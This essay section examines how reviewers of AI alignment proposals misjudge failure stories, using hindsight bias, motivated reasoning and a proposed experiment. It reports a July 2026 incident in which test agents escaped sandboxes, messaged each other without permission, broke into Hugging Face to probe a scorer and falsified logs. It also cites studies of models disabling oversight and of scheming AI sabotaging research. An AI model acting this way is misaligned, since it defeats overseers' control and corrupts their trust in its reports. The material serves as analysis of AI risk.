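These objections seem right about the failure story in particular. The graded predictions are mostly about how capable AI systems would be and how much money companies would make. The steps in which a system becomes misaligned, hides it and takes over come later, so the good grades so far are only weak evidence for them.

Critics can make themselves accountable in the same way. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts, among other things, that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027 and that nothing particularly scary will have happened. The second prediction will be hard to grade because people disagree about what is scary.

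### Christiano's benchmark and the Hugging Face break-in

One of Christiano's suggestions for filling in the video-rating story resembles a later event. In it, developers are training a system to design a new computing cluster, and the system corrupts the benchmarks they use to estimate the cluster's performance.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on very difficult hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, escaped their closed test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

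According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check their method. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

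OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident: cheating to get a higher reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The agents' efforts did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat.

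| | Christiano's suggestion | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The system corrupts a benchmark and gets a higher reward | Agents tried to fool or alter the scoring of a test, without improving their scores |
| Mechanism | Corrupting the benchmark pays better than doing the work | Agents that couldn't do the work looked for another way to pass |
| Detail | One system designs a computing cluster | Hundreds of agents work together on hacking tasks |

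The mechanism in Christiano's suggestion closely matches what happened, the outcome matches partly, and most of the details are wrong. The suggestion also lacks the features that surprised investigators most, such as the number of agents and how readily they helped each other.

The good match on mechanism deserves less credit than it might seem, because researchers already knew in 2021 that AI systems exploit flaws in how people score them. OpenAI itself mentions a game-playing agent from about a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. Christiano also gave no date or probability for the corrupted benchmark. He thought this kind of failure was fairly likely eventually, so he would not have been proved wrong if it had not happened yet.

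The incident also didn't test the video-rating proposal, because OpenAI wasn't choosing the agents' actions by having people rate predicted videos, and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. But they also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. People might have relied on those records too, so that part is closer to Christiano's story.

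Someone who scored the mechanism too early would have found a weaker match with Christiano's suggestion. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. Stealing answers is a way to cheat on a test without corrupting it. METR's report a month later made the match closer. OpenAI's account still describes looking up solutions as a main cause, but adds that concern about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the answers.

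METR's conclusion about motive could also change. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to examine and delegated much of the work to AI agents they described as often unreliable. Their data also left out a small part of the activity they were investigating. It would be sensible to score the outcome first and leave the mechanism open until investigators broadly agree.

### Hindsight and generous scoring

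Once people know what happened, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate how likely four possible results had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance on average, while people told that the British had won gave it about 57 percent. People told that the Gurkhas had won gave that result 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among those who didn't know. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they had not known the result, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

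People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the outcomes they thought had occurred. A reviewer who says "I always thought that would happen" may be making the same mistake, which a dated record of their forecast would reveal.

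Hindsight can also make people judge others unfairly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. On-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Their decision looks like an obvious mistake now, and it may have been one. To judge it fairly, one would want to know how many similar alerts the staff had seen and how many of those had turned out to be harmless.

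Choosing only the stories that came true makes the people who told them look more reliable than they are. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in a scenario published in 2021, then lists some exceptions. American limits on chip exports to China came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, AI systems beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not appear.

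The scenario may still have been impressive, but to judge that, readers would need to know how many other people had published scenarios. If 50 people publish scenarios, and each has a 4 percent chance of looking impressive five years later through luck alone, there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one will. A second forecast by the same person, such as Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*, is a better test because readers know about it before it succeeds or fails.

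*2025 in AI predictions* guards against this problem by scoring many people's predictions together, including the failures. For example, one forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that a certain series of AI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025, and none did. Christiano offered the corrupted benchmark alongside several other suggestions, such as the email to an outside attacker, and a fair score would likewise count them all.

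Loose matching is harder to avoid because a sentence often came true on a narrow reading but not on a broad one. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* gives an example from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another AI forecaster. On the narrow reading, he claimed only that the most advanced models would stay proprietary, which was still true. The grader used a broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it, and explained the choice so that others could dispute it.

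Even the person who wrote a prediction can misjudge it. The forecaster in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After news about AI proofs, she decided she had been wrong, then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous. Having a second person decide in advance what would count as the prediction coming true would prevent some of these problems.

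### Anecdotes and contrived tests

Even a well-scored match is a single case. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, relies too much on single cases. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The ape researchers reported striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Much of what Nim did also fitted a simpler explanation, that he had learned to keep signing until someone gave him an orange.

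Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI research. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, then let it discover that its developers wanted something different. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism, which may have been scheming but may also have been following a forceful instruction. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the evidence was too weak for strong claims either way, and ask for better control conditions and clearer theories. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or harmless.

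The criticism fits some studies better than others, since some include a comparison. In one, a model was told either to hide dangerous knowledge or to answer normally. Under the consistency standard, a contrived test can also be enough, because a single case shows that the behaviour is possible. But it can't show how often the behaviour would occur without the contrivance, so it is much less useful to a reviewer who needs a probability.

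The events of July 2026 answer part of the criticism. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the investigators had over 70,000 messages and files to study instead of a few striking quotations. OpenAI also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, about 22 percent, but those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. This suggests that impossible tasks had a lot to do with the behaviour.

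It is less clear that the agents were scheming. OpenAI had given them the goal of passing the test, and they were deceptive mainly towards an automated scorer. Much of what they did may have been trying anything until the reward came, as it was with Nim, but that is not reassuring in a system that can break into other companies.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. This makes the problem hard to dismiss as an isolated case, but estimating how often it happens would also require knowing how many times agents ran without incident.

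### After a recent incident

An event like the break-in makes similar stories come to mind more easily, so reviewers may think them likelier than the evidence justifies. Stories in which agents secretly exchange messages may now seem almost certain. Less dramatic stories, such as one in which raters stop noticing a harmful side effect, may get even less attention.

The evidence is mixed on whether an incident makes failure stories that don't resemble it seem less likely. In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper-style account of someone's death and then estimate how many people die from various causes. The account raised their estimates for many kinds of risk, and estimates for similar risks rose no more than those for unrelated ones. They attributed this to mood. An alarming incident could therefore make every failure story seem more likely for a while.

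Dissimilar failure stories are more likely to lose out when a reviewer has a fixed amount to divide among them. Giving one story more of the total leaves less for the others, as it does when someone weighs the possible causes of a car's failure to start. Time is also limited, so a reviewer who spends an afternoon on a story about message boards can't spend it on one about tired raters.

But failure stories don't usually exclude one another, so evidence for one need not count against the rest. To decide how much an incident should change the probability of a story, a reviewer can use the rule

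new odds = old odds × P(incident if the story is true) / P(incident if the story is false).

Suppose the reviewer gave a story about cooperating agents a 10 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and thinks the incident was three times as likely if that story is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 9, which is a 25 percent chance. If the incident was equally likely whether or not the story about tired raters is true, the reviewer should not change that story's probability.

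In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives an example of how difficult these judgements are. She lists five things she had been wrong about before the investigation, including the agents' motives and how many there were. She then writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to secretly establish themselves inside an AI company.

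She has seen more of the evidence than almost anyone, so her forecast may be sound and not just a reaction to an alarming week. It has a deadline, which makes it easier to check. But it is about what agents will be able to do, so if none of them tries, people may disagree about whether she was right.

An incident can also change the risk itself. OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly and monitoring its agents more closely, which may make an exact repeat there less likely, even though that is the story people now remember. Reviewers could estimate the probability of every story on their list soon after an incident and again three months later. If an estimate has fallen and no new evidence explains the drop, the first estimate was probably a reaction to the news.

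## Whether the errors make review too harsh or too lax

Added detail can make a review too harsh, and missed causes can make it too lax. The net effect depends on the size of each error and on the rule that turns a reviewer's estimates into a verdict. A small model with invented numbers shows how much the rule matters.

### A proposal with ten ways to fail

Suppose a proposal has ten independent routes to failure, each with a probability of 2 percent. The chance that at least one of them happens is

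1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

The reviewers find four of the ten. Misled by the detail in the stories, they put each one at 3 percent instead of 2. They leave nothing for the routes they missed, so their estimate of the total is

1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11 percent.

If their organisation rejects any proposal with a single failure story at 2.5 percent or more, they will wrongly reject this one, because none of the routes is really that likely. If it instead rejects proposals whose total chance of failure is at least 15 percent, the same reviewers with the same estimates will wrongly accept it, because the true total is 18 percent.

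While the probabilities are small, there is a rough way to predict which way the reviewers' total will be wrong:

estimated total / true total ≈ share of routes found × exaggeration of each.

Here the reviewers find four in ten routes to failure and exaggerate the risk of each 1.5 times, so their estimate is only about 60 percent of the total risk (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6). They would have to exaggerate each risk 2.5 times for the two errors to cancel.

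The 1983 forecasting experiments suggest roughly how large the exaggeration might be. People gave the detailed flood about 1.4 times the probability of the general one, and gave an invasion of Poland together with a diplomatic break about 3.4 times the probability of the break alone. If reviewers exaggerate by a factor of 1.4, they will underestimate the total probability unless they find about 71 percent of the routes. At a factor of 3.4, they need to find only about 29 percent. These ratios are a loose guide because they compare two groups' estimates with each other, not with the true probabilities.

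### When the direction changes

Changing the invented numbers can produce either error under either rule.

| Case | True total | Reviewers' total | Reject if one story reaches 2.5% | Reject if total reaches 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten routes at 2%; four found, each put at 3% | 18% | 11% | False rejection | False acceptance |
| The same, but six found | 18% | 17% | False rejection | Correct |
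| The same, but four found that seem strange, each put at 0.5% | 18% | 2% | Correct | False acceptance |
| Ten routes at 1%; eight found, each put at 3% | 10% | 22% | False rejection | False rejection |
| One strange route at 5% and nine at 1%; the strange one found and put at 0.5%, three others found and put at 1.5% | 13% | 5% | False acceptance | Correct |

In the last case, the reviewers know about the most dangerous route but dismiss it, perhaps because it sounds like a film. A rule about single stories is then too lax, although it is usually the rule more likely to penalize exaggeration.

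Reviewers can also set aside some probability for the routes they haven't found. In the first case, those six routes have a combined probability of about 11 percent. The mechanics who saw the shortened fault tree made 41 percent of the correct adjustment. Reviewers who did as well would set aside about 5 percent, which would bring their total to 16 percent and lead them to correctly reject the proposal. Reviewers who did no better than the students, at 16 to 28 percent of the correct adjustment, would set aside 2 or 3 percent and still pass it.

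All of this assumes the routes are independent. If all ten always happened together, reviewers who found six of them would still estimate 17 percent when the true figure was 2 percent, and would reject a proposal they should have passed.

### The same reviewers under the consistency standard

Overestimating a story's probability doesn't matter under the consistency standard, because any consistent story counts, however unlikely. But reviewers can still miss stories or misjudge whether a story contradicts itself.

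Suppose a reviewer has a 40 percent chance of finding any given failure story, and recognises that a consistent story is consistent 93 percent of the time. The 93 percent figure is how often college applicants in Pisa judged consistent sets of statements correctly when given the easier wording. If the proposal has exactly one consistent failure story, the reviewer will miss or wrongly dismiss it 63 percent of the time. If it has ten, and the chances are independent, the reviewer will miss or wrongly dismiss all of them only about 1 percent of the time. Review is therefore most likely to be too lax toward proposals with very few ways to fail, which developers would also be keenest to use.

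Now suppose the proposal has no consistent failure story, but a breaker offers five stories that each contain a hidden contradiction. The applicants in Pisa caught 85 percent of contradictions with the easier wording. A reviewer who catches them at the same rate has a 56 percent chance of accepting at least one of the five stories and so rejecting a sound proposal. The breaker can raise that chance by telling more stories.

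These rates probably make reviewers look more accurate than they are. If they were accurate, they suggest what might happen to 100 proposals when only five are sound and each of the other 95 has ten consistent failure stories. The reviewer would wrongly reject about three of the sound proposals and wrongly pass about one of the flawed ones. About three proposals would therefore pass, one of them flawed.

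### The case that critics reject too readily

One argument that adversarial review is too harsh is that a breaker needs only one consistent failure story. Shah's template for such a story, in which developers overlook some circumstance and the model misbehaves in it, seems to fit every proposal.

An ARC contest shows how demanding this can be. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A strategy had to work in a world with every troublesome property ARC had described so far, or come with an argument that some of those properties were impossible or inconsistent with each other. There, the gap between the AI system's concepts and people's can be arbitrarily large, and the system may tamper with the sensors so thoroughly that nothing done afterwards would reveal it. ARC acknowledged that such situations "may or may not come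 up in practice". If ARC posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to deal with that one too.

ARC also described a very general strategy for breakers, which is to suppose that the model learns to do exactly what training rewards. A builder could reply that this isn't realistic, for instance because training also penalises complexity. That reply makes likelihood relevant again, so in practice ARC's game was probably a little more forgiving than a strict reading of the consistency standard implies.

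A more practical complaint is that rejecting a proposal doesn't stop a company from building an AI system, and the company may use a worse method instead. If the rejected method had an 18 percent chance of failing and the company's usual method has a 40 percent chance, the rejection more than doubled the risk. This is a good reason to compare proposals with whatever developers would otherwise do, but the consistency standard provides no way to do that.

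But the contest also shows how a group can limit the harm from harsh verdicts. A strategy could win $5,000 just by forcing ARC to think of a new counterexample, and ARC gave four people prizes for earlier proposals while adding counterexamples to those proposals. When a rejected idea earns money and stays in public view, someone else can still notice if the objection was wrong.

### The case that reviewers pass unsafe designs

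Someone who thinks review is too lax would point to the failure stories nobody has written. Anyone can check a story once it is written down, but there is almost no way to check a claim that no others exist. The Teton Dam collapsed in 1976 after engineers felt certain that they had dealt with the serious problems.

Builders also revise their proposals until the breaker runs out of objections. This removes some flaws but tends to leave the ones that are hard to find. If a builder tries ten unsafe versions of a method, and reviewers have an independent 10 percent chance of missing the problem in each, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one version passes. That version will look better than the others even though it isn't.

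Missed routes may also be more dangerous than in ordinary engineering, because a system that searches for the highest-rated plan can find them. If each of the six missed routes in the model had a probability of 4 percent instead of 2, the true chance of failure would rise to 28 percent, but the reviewers' estimate would stay at 11 percent.

The weakness of this argument is that, like Shah's template, it applies to every proposal, because nobody can show that a list of failure stories is complete. People who rely on the argument should be able to say what search for such stories would satisfy them.

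Both cases can be right, because reviewers can exaggerate the chance of every story they find and still underestimate the total chance of failure. The worry about laxness seems stronger when deciding whether to build a very capable system, to the extent that the decision depends on that total. To avoid underestimating it, reviewers would have to find most of the routes to failure, exaggerate heavily, or allow generously for routes they haven't found. The worry about harshness seems more serious when researchers are only choosing which ideas to keep working on, and drop an idea over one frightening story.

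### When people stop looking

The model assumes reviewers have no stake in the outcome. Real builders want their proposals to succeed, and breakers may want their stories to stand, which can affect how long each keeps looking for a contradiction.

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of the experiment. Participants put saliva on a test strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

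Ditto and Lopez also had people judge a student's intelligence from information they saw one piece at a time. Most of it was damning, and participants could stop as soon as they had reached a firm conclusion. Those who liked the student kept going, apparently hoping to find something good, while those who disliked him soon stopped.

A builder reading a failure story hopes to find a mistake in it, and so has a motive to keep looking. Suppose the story contains a contradiction that a reader has a 20 percent chance of spotting in each hour of looking. A builder who looks for five hours has about a 67 percent chance of finding it, while a breaker who is pleased with the story and stops after one hour has a 20 percent chance. When the mistake is in the builder's own argument, the breaker is the one with a motive to keep looking, and the builder is more likely to stop early and miss it.

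Many experiments have found that people are harder on information they don't like. Edwards and Smith (1996) proposed that when an argument conflicts with people's beliefs, they search their memories for material to refute it, and reported two experiments that supported this. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found that people reading about gun control and affirmative action argued against opposing points and accepted supporting ones uncritically. Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants and found that people judged identical information more favourably when it suited their political side. The average correlation was 0.245, so political fit accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in judgements. Liberals and conservatives showed about the same amount of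 bias.

The effect is real but too small to determine anyone's verdict by itself, and the evidence for it comes from politics. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) suggest that people reason this way mostly when a conclusion matters to their sense of who they are, but say that the conditions need more research. Someone who has spent years warning about AI or building it may well meet that condition, while someone with less invested who is reviewing a stranger's proposal may not.

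Bias can also be hard to distinguish from good sense. ARC told contestants that it suspected better training data alone could not solve the problem, and that it would hold proposals of that kind to a higher bar. The extra scrutiny was a sensible use of ARC's time if its experience supported the suspicion, but a mistake if it had merely grown used to rejecting such ideas.

Motivated people can still be very useful in a review. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) point out that someone who wants to reject a claim tends to search more thoroughly and so is more likely to find real flaws. *Nudges in a post-truth world* notes that people are better at both detecting and imagining problems with claims they want to reject. It describes a study in which people with strong views on capital punishment read equally strong evidence for and against its value as a deterrent and became more certain of their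 views. So it seems best to let builders and breakers search for each other's mistakes and leave the verdict to people who have worked for neither side.

Asking reviewers to read both sides would probably not be enough. In three studies, *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* found that people's preferences biased how they evaluated information, but not which information they chose to look at. Participants said they had aimed for a balance of positive and negative information.

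In a review of research on confirmation bias, Nickerson distinguishes people who build a one-sided case on purpose from people who do it without noticing. A breaker appointed to attack a proposal is in the first group, like a defence lawyer, and everyone knows to expect a one-sided case. A builder who has gradually become attached to a method may give an equally one-sided account and believe it is balanced.

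### How harsh critics look to others

Breakers may also gain from being harsh. Progress-Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes experiments that the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1983 as "Brilliant but cruel". She altered *New York Times* book reviews to be either negative or positive. Readers rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent and more competent. In related work, people gave more critical ratings when they thought their audience had higher status than they did.

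A junior researcher who reviews a proposal in front of senior colleagues might be harsher than they would be alone, and the harshness might impress those colleagues. In many jobs, a critic's reputation eventually suffers if the things they condemn turn out well. But if a failure story is about a system that nobody will build for ten years, nobody can check it against the real system until then, so how clever the critic sounds may count for more.

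This pressure may affect alignment review, but two experiments on book reviews are weak evidence of how strong it is. In many companies, reviewers probably face the opposite pressure, to approve whatever a team has already worked on for a year.

In *A Festschrift for Teresa Amabile*, Justin Berg offers some initial evidence that optimistic, benevolent judges may evaluate creative ideas more accurately than critical judges do. Even if that holds up, it may not apply to safety review. Benevolence could help a judge see what an odd but promising idea might become, whereas a safety reviewer has to notice the one thing that could go badly wrong. Benevolence might still help earlier, when researchers are deciding which rough proposals deserve more work.

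Organisations could reduce the reward for harshness by collecting anonymous written verdicts before any discussion. They could also decide in advance what would count against a proposal. Some scientific journals do something similar by reviewing a study's design before anyone has collected the data. According to the editorial *Registered Reports*, reviewers who already know the results are likely to let their existing beliefs influence how they judge a study's quality. If they see only the design, they have more reason to ask whether it is a fair test.

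### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

If biased judgement came mainly from not having heard the other side, a long and careful exchange of arguments should reduce it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of such an exchange, held in April and May 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments.

The participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and joined video calls where they had to summarise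 each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives the median answers to this and other questions.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
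| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes people very unhappy within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |

The estimates of catastrophe by 2100 moved slightly closer together, but arguments seem to have contributed little. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose.

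Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. It also isn't unusual for people to keep their views after working with opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

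At least one of the groups must be badly wrong about the chance of catastrophe by 2100. If 20 percent is about right, the sceptics' way of judging would make review far too lax, and if 0.12 percent is about right, the concerned group's way would make it far too harsh. The study couldn't show which group was wrong, but they differed in ways that match known errors. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which people often find more convincing than they should. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, much as people living on flood plains expect no flood worse than the ones they remember. Neither habit proves that a group was wrong, since some long arguments are sound and the world often does change slowly.

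Evidence may change minds more than argument does, though not quickly. One of the best questions the participants found was whether an organisation like METR would report by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Sceptics said real demonstrations of danger would move them more than theory. Asking the same 22 people again after the Hugging Face break-in would be informative.

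### Why conceptual work is hard to judge

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith gives a reason why such disagreements last. People can judge some research by whether a clear number improved. In what he calls normal science, they can run experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research they can do neither, so they must rely mostly on "just thinking about it". His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

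Much alignment research is normal science in this sense, but a failure story about a system nobody has built is mostly conceptual. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to learn from and few experts to give feedback.

He is more optimistic about research that people can test, and thinks AI systems could eventually do much of it. Some of that work could go into finding better ways to evaluate conceptual research. But he warns that evaluation would need to meet a higher standard if the AI systems doing the research were scheming, because they might sabotage the research or hold back their best ideas. A scheming system that understood reviewers' habits could also propose methods whose failures are dull and hard to imagine, or attack a good method with a vivid, detailed story about how it would fail. An error that is roughly harmless among honest reviewers,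 because it sometimes helps the builder and sometimes the breaker, could then become a serious weakness.

### An experiment with known flaws

The experiments on motivated reasoning mostly used political arguments and personal test results, and the 2023 collaboration had no known correct answers to check judgments against. To find out whether reviewers of alignment proposals are too harsh or too lax, researchers would need proposals whose flaws they already know.

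An experimenter might write 12 short proposals for training a small AI system to do a task honestly, then train the system many times with each method. Six of the methods would contain a flaw that made the system cheat in some situation the proposal didn't mention. The other six would have shown no serious failure in any run. Reviewers would see the proposals but not the results.

Chance would decide which version of each proposal a reviewer saw:

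- the proposal alone
- the proposal with a bare failure story of two or three sentences
- the proposal with a longer story that adds details, such as the name of a file, but no new reason to expect failure

Some stories about the flawed proposals would describe the real flaw, and others a failure that never happened. The experimenters would plant a contradiction in some of the false stories. Each reviewer would estimate the probability of the story and of failure from any cause, say whether the story was consistent, and decide whether to reject the proposal. Other reviewers could search for failure stories themselves, which would show how many of the real flaws people miss and how much probability they leave for flaws they haven't found.

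The experimenters would also have to allow for reviewers who simply reject more of everything. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* deals with a similar problem by separating three influences on whether people believe a false claim: how well they tell true from false, how readily they accept claims in general, and how much they favour their own side. A standard measure of how well reviewers tell flawed proposals from sound ones is

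sensitivity = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of flawed proposals they reject, F is the share of sound ones they reject, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The numbers below are invented.

| Version of the story | Flawed proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |
| Detailed | 90% | 46% | 1.38 |

Results like these would mean that detail had made reviewers harsher without making them better at telling good proposals from bad ones. If detail instead raised the first column and left the second unchanged, it would have helped them tell the two apart. To test the effect of roles, the experimenters could tell some reviewers they were on the builder's team and others they were on the breaker's, then compare how the two groups judged the same story.

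The experiment would need roughly 390 independent verdicts for each version of the story to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rejection rates of 50 and 60 percent. That is about 33 reviewers per version if everyone judges all 12 proposals, and more in practice because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. Few people work on alignment, so the experimenters might have to include machine learning engineers and check whether specialists respond differently.

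The answers would apply most directly to systems like the ones in the experiment. Small systems can cheat on a task, but they probably can't create a false picture that convinces everyone watching. A method that never failed in a hundred runs could also still fail in the next one. The experimenters could partly allow for this by including a few flaws that appear only when the system becomes more capable, and checking whether reviewers who saw the smaller version had predicted them.
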